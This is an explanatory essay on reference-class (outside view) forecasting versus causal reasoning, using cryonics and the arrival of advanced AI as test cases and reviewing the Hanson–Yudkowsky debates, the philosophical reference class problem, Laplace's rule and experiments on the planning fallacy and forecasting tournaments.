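# The outside view and first-principles reasoning about transformative technology, with cryonics as the test case

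## Two ways to forecast, and the two questions

A forecaster who takes the outside view looks up how similar cases turned out and expects the new case to go much the same way. A forecaster who reasons from first principles figures out how the technology works and what would have to happen for it to succeed. For technologies that nobody has built yet, the two methods often give very different answers. Since the 2000s, people interested in the long-run future have argued over which method to believe, particularly on the questions of whether cryonics patients will ever live again and when advanced AI will arrive.

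The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across the distinction by accident. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes how, in 1976, he was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team needed to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage of building a curriculum from scratch. The expert said that about 40% of them had later given up. Of the rest, he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

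Kahneman and Lovallo read this as roughly an even chance of failure. Nobody on the team disputed the figures or acted on them. The work took about eight years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that by then he had left the team and the country, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook went unused.

The expert's answer has all the parts of an *outside view*, a forecast from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, also called reference class forecasting. The teams he remembered are the *reference class*, the past cases with which a forecaster compares the new one. The *base rate* is the share of that class that had a given outcome, here 40% for giving up. A *causal argument* starts instead from an account of how the thing works and what must happen. Kahneman calls this the inside view. The team made a crude version by assuming that the remaining chapters would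 go at the pace of the two already written, and the more cautious members added a few months' margin. This left out the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that later delayed the work, because nobody could have foreseen them individually.

Kahneman admits that one story proves little. He calls the accuracy of the expert's forecast "surely a fluke" and bases his case for the method on the more modest claim that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. People have since also used "outside view" more broadly. The EA Forum glossary entry *Inside vs. outside view* records that some writers use it to mean taking other people's opinions into account, or looking at a person's behaviour from the third-person perspective. Neither use requires a record of past outcomes, so evidence for the strict method does not apply to either.

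### Why people neglect past cases

The curriculum expert knew the record all along, yet the estimate on his own slip of paper was in the same range as everyone else's. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) offered an explanation in *Intuitive Prediction*, a research report that they published as an article in 1979. They distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases came out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

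People underestimate the time and cost of projects partly because they underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. A building goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance that at least one happens. Planners who know this tend to add some slack, but they stay too close to their original estimate. Wishful thinking plays a role too, though Kahneman and Tversky noted that people underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for doing so.

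The rest of their explanation concerns how unique a problem feels. Detailed knowledge of a project, or deep involvement in it, hides its resemblance to other projects. The wording of the question also affects whether people notice the resemblance. Someone asked "What will this product cost to develop?" starts adding up components, but the same person is more likely to think of other products that ran over budget if asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget.

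Their remedy did not throw the expert's judgment away. It pulled the judgment towards the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how predictable such things are:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If she could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. It would be 4,000 if she had no predictive power (ρ = 0) and 12,000 if she had perfect foresight (ρ = 1).

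Such a rule will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation, and replied that a fallible forecaster who wants to catch the few real exceptions will also wrongly predict many others. Their reply is persuasive for a publisher, who brings out many books and can live with missing a bestseller, but less so for someone asking about a single development that would matter enormously if it happened. They also said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure.

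### When the choice of method matters

For recurring problems, it hardly matters which method a forecaster claims to use. Kahneman and Tversky reported that weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature that were wrong about as often as the forecasters said they would be. These forecasters see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome each time, so their judgment already reflects the past record.

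The two methods give different forecasts when a project is new to the people planning it, as the curriculum was. A record of similar projects usually exists, and someone only has to ask for it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that actual costs differed from forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues reviewed was a reference class forecast. He thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are unfamiliar locally but use well-known technology. For example, a city building its first metro line can use the records of other cities' lines.

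For an unfamiliar technology, there may be no such list. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is then harder to choose, and that a method built on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky had already described some forecasting problems as "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information available. One of their examples was predicting the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. In such a case, they wrote, the expert "must rely exclusively on singular information". Their correction formula requires a class average and a value for ρ, and a forecaster may have no defensible figure for either when a technology has no precedent.

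They did suggest getting around this by changing the quantity. The costs of two very different inventions are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets may not be. Lovallo and Kahneman made a similar suggestion in 2003, in a passage Collins quotes in *The outside view*. A manager planning a chemical plant around a new process will instinctively compare it with plants that make the same product. She may do better to compare it with other plants that used a new process, because the newness may matter more than the product. This advice is sensible, and it also shows how much judgment goes into choosing the class.

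In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, debated on the mailing list extropy-chat whether the outside view could be applied to AI. Hanson (2005) started the thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, by asking whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation and don't check how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky replied that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson suggested building one by collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how often, and how soon, the events happened. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that anyone who makes up a reference class after forming an opinion will pick one that suits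 the opinion. He thought the curriculum forecast had worked because its class was obvious.

Hanson had a good reply. He quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's own warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful records exist. Overconfident planners tend to believe that nothing like their project has happened before. He added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view tends to improve on it. But he described his count without doing it, and his evidence came mostly from tasks that many people had done before.

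Yudkowsky's later dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* considers what a forecaster should do without an outside view. Engineers can predict how a new bridge will behave, even if no identical bridge exists, because they understand its parts precisely. This is a causal argument, and a far better one than the curriculum team's guess from two finished chapters. But when a process is both new and poorly understood, according to the dialogue, reasoning about its internals is very uncertain, and neither method may give a good forecast. Cryonics and advanced AI both fall somewhere between these two cases, and much of the disagreement is about where.

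### Will anyone revive cryonics patients?

Cryonics is the preservation of a legally dead person, or of the brain alone, usually at very low temperature, in the hope of later revival. At one American provider, described in Wikiwand's *Cryonics Institute*, staff can start only after a declaration of legal death, ideally within two minutes of the heart stopping and no later than 15. They pump protective chemicals through the body so that the tissue vitrifies, turning to glass as it cools instead of forming ice. They then cool the body to −196 °C over a day or two and store it in a tank of liquid nitrogen. Revival would require that the preserved tissue still hold enough information to restore someone who thinks and acts much like the original person. As Hanson (2024) points out in *Cryonics Chances*, it would also require an organisation that keeps the patient safe for as long as it takes,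 and a future civilisation able and willing to revive them. Fortune (2024) reports that no one has ever been revived. In the same report, proponents draw hope from recent preservation experiments, while a refrigeration scientist considers revival still a remote prospect.

Very few people have signed up for cryonics. Hanson put the number at about 4,000 worldwide in 2024. The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members and 264 human patients that December. Alcor, the other large American provider, had 1,397 members at the end of 2021, counting only people who had completed their legal and financial arrangements, and Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* has since reported that Alcor passed 1,500. An undated comparison site, CryoComparisons, lists more than 750 members for Tomorrow Biostasis in Berlin. The three memberships add up to roughly 4,500. This total is approximate because the figures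 are from different dates, and CryoComparisons lists some 260 fewer members for the Cryonics Institute than the Institute does. According to the same sources, the three providers have a little over 500 people in storage.

A base rate needs finished cases, and all 500 of those patients' cases are still open, because the providers are storing them for a medicine that does not exist yet. The count of zero revivals therefore doesn't give a base rate. Anyone who wants an outside view of cryonics has to build it from other records, such as those of other speculative medical ideas or of organisations that promised to last for centuries.

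### When will advanced AI arrive?

Forecasts about AI usually concern a date, which depends heavily on the event being forecast. Two people who agree completely about the pace of research can therefore give very different dates. One common target is *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other targets are a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, machines that do every job better and more cheaply than people, and a system that passes some fixed test. These events could be many years apart. A system might pass the test long before businesses reorganise around it, and machines won't do every job until they can do the one that is hardest to automate, which may well be physical.

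The definition also affects the choice of reference class. Forecasters who treat advanced AI as one more invention would naturally look at how long other inventions took. Those who define it by its effect on the economy would look instead at the few earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a 2010 dispute on the forum LessWrong in which one side preferred a class of beliefs in a coming new world, all of which had allegedly failed. The outcome is easier to define for cryonics, since most people would recognise a revived patient, but there is much less to observe in the meantime. AI researchers can test each new system as it appears, while a cryonics patient gives no comparable sign of progress.

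How much weight does each method deserve when the track record is thin and the mechanism is only partly understood? Must the answer be the same for cryonics and AI? Someone who dismisses cryonics because bold promises usually fail, yet accepts a detailed causal argument that AI will soon transform the world, may be applying a double standard. Or the causal argument may be better for one technology than for the other, which we would have to judge from the evidence on each.

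## Choosing the past cases: the dispute over cryonics and the singularity

In 2010, a LessWrong user called taw tried to answer both questions with the outside view alone. Taw's targets were cryonics and the *singularity*, which on that forum usually meant an intelligence explosion: an AI improves its own design, uses the improvement to make further ones, and soon leaves human ability far behind. The argument has three premises:

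1. Cryonics is one of many things that promise eternal or very long life, and none of these has ever worked.
2. The singularity is one of many beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and none of these has ever come true.
3. A new member of a class should get the success rate of the class.

Taw concluded that cryonics and the singularity both deserve a probability of about zero. Taw accepted that a causal argument can sometimes give the right answer when the data are precise, but expected the outside view to do about as well in nearly all of those cases. Taw also invited readers to name a reference class in which cryonics or the singularity looked likely, and they proposed about a dozen, though Taw had doubted that anyone would find a convincing one.

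### Are the success rates really zero?

Many members of the first class are religious afterlives. Nobody alive can check whether a dead believer is in heaven, so these promises have no recorded outcome and can't count as failures. The rest are earthly promises, such as the alchemists' elixir of life. Their record is terrible, but the claim for cryonics is more modest. It is only that later doctors could repair some people whom today's doctors declare dead. A revived person could still die in a car crash.

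Several commenters noticed a more general problem, which is that before a technology first works, the record of attempts to do the same thing is either empty or a list of failures. In 1900, every attempt at powered heavier-than-air flight had failed. If such a record were enough to justify a probability of zero, it would have ruled out aeroplanes and most other inventions. Taw replied that most things permitted by the laws of physics never happen. This is a reason to start with a low probability, but not a probability of zero.

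*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* gives a similar example from nuclear physics. Someone who classed fission chain reactions as "amazing new energy sources" would have given them a tiny probability of working, and would have been wrong. But this example was chosen after its outcome was known. To learn whether the class was a good guide, we would also need a list of the amazing new energy sources that failed.

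The second premise depends on what counts as a new world. Commenters offered farming, the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Taw answered that these changes were gradual, while believers in the singularity expect a sudden one. Another commenter raised a better objection to the counterexamples, which was that taw's class consists of predictions, and it is easy to believe in penicillin after someone has invented it. To refute the 0%, the critics needed examples of people who had foreseen the Industrial Revolution. One of them claimed that many industrialists had understood what was happening, but it is much easier to recognise a change already under way than to predict it.

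The second class also includes predictions of the end of humanity. Their record would look the same whether or not they were reasonable, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true.

Taw also proposed a more defensible class, predictions that depend on technology nowhere near existing. Taw put its success rate at slightly above zero, and some commenters who rejected the other classes accepted this one. But no one in the thread gave a count of such predictions, and counting them is hard. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that forecasters had often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy.

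### Why a class predicts anything

Another user, Roko, asked why premise 3 should ever hold. He answered that when we group things by their visible features, we usually also group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. Kahneman's curriculum team visibly resembled other teams, and it turned out to have similar delays. Defining the class simply also helps, because it leaves the forecaster less room to choose cases that suit the desired answer.

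Taw groups cryonics with other things that people believe will give them an extremely long life. One plausible cause of these beliefs is that people badly want them to be true and accept weak arguments for them. Cryonicists may well share this weakness, so the class is some evidence about how far to trust their enthusiasm. It is much weaker evidence about whether a cooled brain keeps its structure, which depends on chemistry and temperature. Roko pointed out that cryonics does better when grouped with medical interventions that have a well-accepted scientific theory behind them. He thought it resembled religion in some ways and heart transplants in others.

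Someone in the thread proposed a class of technologies that let people recover from what doctors would once have considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants, cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the defibrillator. But all three concern the heart, which, unlike the brain, a surgeon can replace without changing who the patient is. The proposer also listed only successes, which guarantees a success rate of 100%. The full class would include every failed technique for bringing back the dead.

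Another commenter went further and proposed the class of technologies that depend only on recovering biological information from a nearly frozen state and on particles of the same kind being interchangeable. Taw asked what else was in this class. The commenter suggested MRI scanners, but a third user objected that MRI doesn't recover enough detail to get anything working again. The class was so narrow that it contained hardly anything but cryonics. Putting cryonics in it also meant assuming that cryonics has no other requirements, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

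A less ambitious suggestion was to compare cryonics with technical projects on poorly understood systems, which would include most medical research. The person who proposed this class thought it gave cryonics poor odds, though not tiny ones, and put human-level AI in it too. This seems the most sensible of the proposals, because ignorance of how a system works is a plausible reason for projects to fail. But it still doesn't give a specific probability, because a "project" could be a trial of one drug or an attempt to cure ageing, which have very different chances of success.

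One commenter suggested that a good reference class should be hard to vary. Reference classes for cryonics are very easy to vary. A small change to the boundary can turn cryonics from a hopeless case into a promising one, so the forecast depends mostly on where the forecaster draws the boundary.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He demonstrated it in the thread by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never been correct, and telling taw to take the next shot. Another commenter pointed out that someone who doubts the singularity doesn't have to believe that nothing will change, only that this particular change probably won't happen. But Yudkowsky was parodying the method, and he said he didn't believe in it.

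Yudkowsky explained his complaint in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Taw compared self-improving AI to failed prophecies. Hanson compared it to a few past jumps in the rate of growth, including the start of farming. Yudkowsky, if he had to choose, would compare it to the origin of life and to the moment when human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that AI was like his own examples. Nobody can make a forecast from a similarity that becomes apparent only once the outcome is known.

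To show when the outside view does work, Yudkowsky invented some homework data. A student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before it. The forecaster also has well over a hundred similar records from other students. When the student says she will finish the next assignment 8 days early, the forecaster can reply "1 day" and ignore her reasons for thinking this time will be different. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws. The new case differs from the past ones no more than they differ from each other, and much the same causes probably apply to all of them.

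The comparison of differences isn't enough by itself, because a class as mixed as "all inventions" would pass. No new invention would look stranger than the rest. Yudkowsky therefore also required many past cases, similar causes and a new case selected in the same way as the old ones. Self-improving AI fails at least the first two requirements, since Hanson had only about four growth jumps to work with. Taw's class of prophecies is large enough, but it is far from clear that a religious vision and a research programme have the same causes.

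Yudkowsky preferred to use causal reasoning in such cases and accept that it would support only weak, vague predictions. He was probably right about the limits of the analogies, but a forecaster can choose a causal story to suit an opinion as easily as they can choose a reference class.

### Hanson's defence of crude comparisons

This was close to Hanson's position in the 2005 debate on the Extropy list, where he had proposed counting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should choose that class over predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He also pointed out that no list of such predictions existed. Whoever compiled one would have to decide what to include, and would probably remember successes or failures depending on what they wanted to prove.

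Hanson replied that people can do statistics on any dataset by choosing a family of models, deciding beforehand how plausible each model is, and applying Bayes' rule. They don't have to settle on a single class, because they can record several features of each prediction and use a regression to estimate how much each feature matters. He agreed that throwing out cases because of their effect on the answer could bias the result. He also claimed that even a crude outside view usually beats the causal reasoning people actually do, citing simple linear models, which add up a few weighted features and often beat experts' intuitions.

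The regression is a good answer to the complaint about choosing one reference class, if somebody collects the data. Researchers have tested linear models and experts on cases with known outcomes, so they can say that the models do better. Hanson had no such test for unprecedented events, and a regression with several features would need many cases.

In the 2010 comments, Hanson denied that he was trying to end the discussion and described the two methods as a continuum. He wrote that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are, meaning the general concepts used to group and explain things. Outside views tend to use surface features already known to be useful, while inside views tend to use concepts about a thing's internal workings and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to explain what details the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" left out, and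 to check how well other people had done when relying on those concepts. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Hanson had similarly written that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always use concepts learned from old things to understand it. His own concepts came mostly from research on economic growth.

Hanson's criterion is more useful than the labels "inside" and "outside", and it counts against taw's argument as well. "Promises eternal life" is a surface feature that is easy to observe, but nobody has shown that it predicts whether a medical technology will work.

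People can agree on the past cases and still draw opposite forecasts from them. Hanson thought past contacts between peoples were the obvious guide to contact with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extend the trend instead, since contacts had become more peaceful as the people involved gained better technology, which would lead him to expect extremely peaceful aliens. The average of past contacts gives a grimmer forecast, and the list of contacts doesn't show whether to use the average or the trend.

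Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner uses all the evidence, so anyone who wants to discount a causal argument should first show that it is biased. Hanson answered that he was warning about a known tendency to rely too much on one kind of evidence. Someone in taw's thread had explained that critics often can't identify the specific mistake because the typical error is to overlook something that could go wrong, and critics may overlook it too. This is a good reason to lower one's confidence in a detailed plan. It is less clear how much to lower it for a claim about the distant future, because the best-known experiments concern everyday tasks such as homework and Christmas shopping.

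### The reference class problem in philosophy

Philosophers were arguing about this difficulty, known as the *reference class problem*, long before LessWrong existed. In *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but the first suggests that he should stay away and the second that he should go. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. The probability of a single case depends on which class we put it in, and there may be no uniquely right choice.

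Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability in terms of frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This would help Smith if someone had records of English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. Without such records, he has to choose between two broader classes, neither of which contains the other. The narrowest class for someone considering cryonics is cryonics patients, but that class has no final outcomes yet. A forecaster has to use a broader class, which could be medical treatments, frozen tissue or promises of immortality.

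Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects not only the definition of probability as a frequency but also the other main interpretations, unless they avoid it by giving no guidance about what probabilities to assign. Even if a probability is just a person's degree of belief, a reasonable person will want that belief to reflect the relevant statistics, and must decide which ones are relevant. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain them.

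Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. For cryonics, two of them might be:

P(success | the method promises a very long life)

P(success | the method physically preserves the brain)

The first probability could be tiny and the second much larger without contradiction. A person deciding whether to sign up for cryonics still has to choose one to act on, or estimate the probability given both facts, and there are no statistics for the combined case.

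*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, a bank that predicts thousands of loan defaults can check its predictions against what happened in many overlapping groups of borrowers. Neither cryonics nor the singularity offers thousands of outcomes to check.

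### What zero successes imply

Suppose we accept one of taw's classes anyway, along with its record of no successes. The probability for the next member still isn't zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple rule for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century. Assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success p, that the trials are independent, and that before seeing any results we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives each value of p a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The weighted average of p is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

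(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 100 trials with no successes, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%, and after 1,000 it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. It keeps shrinking with more failures, but no finite number of them brings it to zero.

One of taw's critics gave cryonics a chance of 5% or more and asked whether similar forecasts had really come true less often than that. By Laplace's rule, 19 failures and no successes would be enough to bring the estimate below 5%. It would be hard, though, to find 19 forecasts that both sides accepted as similar.

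A small chance of success per trial can also add up to a large chance over many trials. Under the same assumptions, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 trials is 100/201, or almost 50%. So even if nothing of the kind has ever worked, there can still be a good chance that something eventually will if people keep trying.

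These figures depend heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose ten alchemical traditions tested 1,000 recipes for an elixir of life on a million people. Counting traditions gives a chance of 1/12, or about 8%. Counting recipes gives 0.1%, and counting drinkers gives about one in a million. Counting drinkers is clearly wrong, because once a recipe has failed a few times, its further failures add little evidence. Counting recipes has the same fault to a lesser degree if they all relied on the same mistaken chemistry. The number of independent trials is probably closer to the number of different ideas that people tested, but it is hard to say when two ideas differ.

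Laplace's rule gives 1/2 when there have been no trials, which is far too high for a speculative technology. The rule in effect starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which dominate the estimate when the real record is short. It also assumes that the chance of success never changes. As one commenter argued against taw, other inventions can make an old goal easier to reach. Flying machines that failed before light engines existed are weaker evidence about later attempts.

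### Failures and unfinished cases

Nobody has tried to revive any of the 500 or so people in cryonic storage, so they don't count as trials of revival. A forecaster who mistakenly counted each one as a failure and applied Laplace's rule would give the next patient a chance of 1/502, or 0.2%.

Medical statisticians routinely deal with unfinished cases, which they call *censored*. If a patient is still alive when a five-year cancer study ends, the researchers know that she survived at least five years but not how long she will live. They use the five years of data and treat the rest as unknown. Similarly, a cryonics patient who has spent 30 years in storage is evidence that a provider can keep someone cold for that long. We can learn almost nothing from the case about whether anyone could revive that patient. The lack of revivals so far is evidence only against predictions that one would have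 happened by now.

Even a count of the cryonics cases with known outcomes would be misleading at this stage. A patient can be lost today if a tank fails or a provider goes bankrupt, but nobody can be revived until the technology exists. The first known outcomes will therefore be failures, even if doctors later revive most of the other patients.

Unfinished cases don't count in favour of cryonics either, because a prophecy or medical procedure with no deadline can remain unfinished forever. Taw's second class also needs sorting into finished and unfinished cases. A prophet who named a year that has since passed was wrong, but one who said only that the new world was coming can't yet be counted as right or wrong. Likewise, people who predict a singularity can build up a track record only if they name a date.

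## What experiments show about the outside view

Researchers have tested versions of Hanson's case for crude outside views using student assignments, films, labour disputes and international politics. The results mostly favour looking at past cases, but the gains are often small, and some studies changed more than one thing at a time.

### How long students take to finish their work

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) first studied 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students expected to submit it in 33.9 days. The 33 who finished while the researchers were still keeping records took an average of 55.5 days. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then. Their forecasts still contained useful information, because the students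 who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). *Backward planning*, a later paper on the planning fallacy, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

Buehler and colleagues asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, and nearly all of these were about the work going according to plan. Only 7% were about their own past projects.

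In the next study, a true experiment, the researchers randomly divided 123 students into three groups and gave them a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline in one or two weeks. The first group just predicted when they would finish. The second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments before making their predictions. The third group did this too, but before predicting they also worked out what date their usual habits implied and described a plausible way they might end up finishing then. A computer recorded when each student finished.

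| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past made no significant difference by itself. Students said that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, and then predicted that they would finish this assignment much earlier. Connecting the past to the new assignment removed the optimism but didn't make the typical error smaller. Students in that group were about as likely to guess too late as too early. Such errors partly cancel out across projects, so this method is more useful for planning many projects than for predicting when a particular one will finish.

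A pure outside view would have done badly here. The students remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished this assignment 2.7 days early when they had one week and 4.9 days early when they had two. If they had all predicted their usual time, their predictions would have been too pessimistic, and by more than the unprompted group's were too optimistic. The obvious reference class was slightly wrong even for this ordinary task, perhaps because the students misremembered their habits or because an hour at a computer was easier to fit in than most assignments.

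In a final study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish. The observers made more use of the other person's past, and they predicted dates that were too late. This limits how far the planning fallacy applies to forecasts of new technology, because the bias towards early dates appeared in people predicting their own work. An engineer who promises a working product by next year is doing the same, but most people with an opinion about cryonics or AI are observers of other people's work.

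### Cost overruns

Flyvbjerg's figures for rail and road overruns come from real projects with a lot of money at stake, but they only record past errors and don't test a remedy. Flyvbjerg blames some of the error on optimism and some on deliberate misrepresentation by people who want a project approved. A reference class can protect a government from both, but only the optimism is evidence of how honest forecasters reason.

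In April 2005, the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting, based on a study of how inaccurate demand forecasts for public works had been. The study shows that planners need a better method, but not that this one works. Testing that would require comparing projects that used the method with similar projects that did not. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret for costs, because a forecast often becomes the budget. If planners raise the forecast and the builders spend the extra money, the forecast will look accurate even though it caused the higher spending.

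Adding a fixed percentage to every estimate has the same limitation as the prompt in the student experiment. If every rail planner added 45%, roughly the average overrun for rail, overruns in a similar set of projects would average about zero. Some projects would still cost far more than the corrected forecast and others far less, and the average wouldn't help anyone predict which.

### Analogies for conflicts, investments and films

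Forecasters often have a handful of loosely similar cases instead of a long list of close ones. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a way to use them. They gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, and asked how each would end. Each description came with a list of three to six possible outcomes. One conflict was a threatened strike by professional athletes, and another was a dispute between two countries over a dam.

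Some experts just chose an outcome. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each conflict's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the target's possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome matched to the most similar conflict as that expert's forecast. They used this rule because they thought experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably.

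In Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper, the experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time on average, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. These averages cover 106 unaided forecasts and 97 forecasts from analogies. The analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% for the dam conflict and from 18% to 57% for the athletes' conflict. Across the other six, the average gain was less than five percentage points.

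This was not a randomised experiment. The researchers emailed experts and used whatever replies they got. Fewer people replied when the task involved listing analogies, because it was more work, and those who did may have been keener or better informed. Green and Armstrong also counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts had been unable to think of any analogies. Those forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so including them did not lower the unaided group's accuracy, even if those experts knew less.

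Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one reached 60% accuracy. This is a correlation, and the experience may have helped them in other ways. The method also isn't strictly an outside view, because each forecast came from a single best match rather than a base rate.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compared these two approaches more directly in a study of private-equity investments, and found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. The group's median forecast for the return on an investment was about 50%, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The article presents the lower figure as more accurate, but the investment was still under way,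 so nobody yet knew its actual return. The gap shows only that the investors expected to do much better than others had.

The other test by Lovallo and colleagues concerned film revenues. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that the only information about each new film was a poster and a description of one or two lines. The researchers collected ratings of how similar each new film was to 40 other films and based the forecast on those ratings. This did better than regression models, which Hanson had proposed as a way to avoid arguments about which class to use. So human judgments of similarity can capture something that measured features miss, at least when there are dozens of films with known revenues to compare. Film executives don't seem to take advantage of this. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the head of one major studio typically used one past film to forecast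 revenue and had never used more than two.

### The forecasting tournaments

The most widely cited evidence for the outside view comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on an experiment in which the project randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training.

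They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is

Brier score = 2(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The researchers averaged the score over all the days a forecast stood. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

In the first year, one group learned to use comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and base rates, average different estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Their average score was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for people with no training, an improvement of 10%. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer the same probability would score 0.42 if that probability were about 54%, and 0.38 if it were about 56%. Training improved scores by between 6% and 12% in each of the four years,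 which is impressive for an hour's work but not enough to make a poor forecaster superb.

Another group in the first year learned to question assumptions, identify the main causes at work, and imagine the best and worst cases. This training, which is much closer to causal argument, improved accuracy by 11%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 10%. In later years the project combined the two kinds of training and added others. The experiment therefore shows that some instruction in careful forecasting helps, but not how much of the benefit came from base rates. The researchers also left out people who answered 30 or fewer questions, which could bias the comparison if training affected who kept answering.

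The evidence for comparison classes in particular is correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked comparison classes for 580 of 6,714 explanations, and those forecasts were the most accurate. Their average score relative to other forecasts on the same question, where lower is better, was 0.17, compared with 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked and 0.49 for untrained forecasters.

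Forecasts were scored relative to others on the same question, which addresses the worry that people used comparison classes on easy questions. But better forecasters may have been more likely to mention comparison classes. Post-mortem analysis, a review of past mistakes, was associated with the worst scores, and Chang and colleagues suggest that people usually do one after a forecast has gone badly. Those scores therefore don't show that reviewing mistakes makes people less accurate, and the good scores for comparison classes need the same caution. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although at most 102 trained forecasters met the threshold for the main comparison that year and many of the explanations must have come from the same people.

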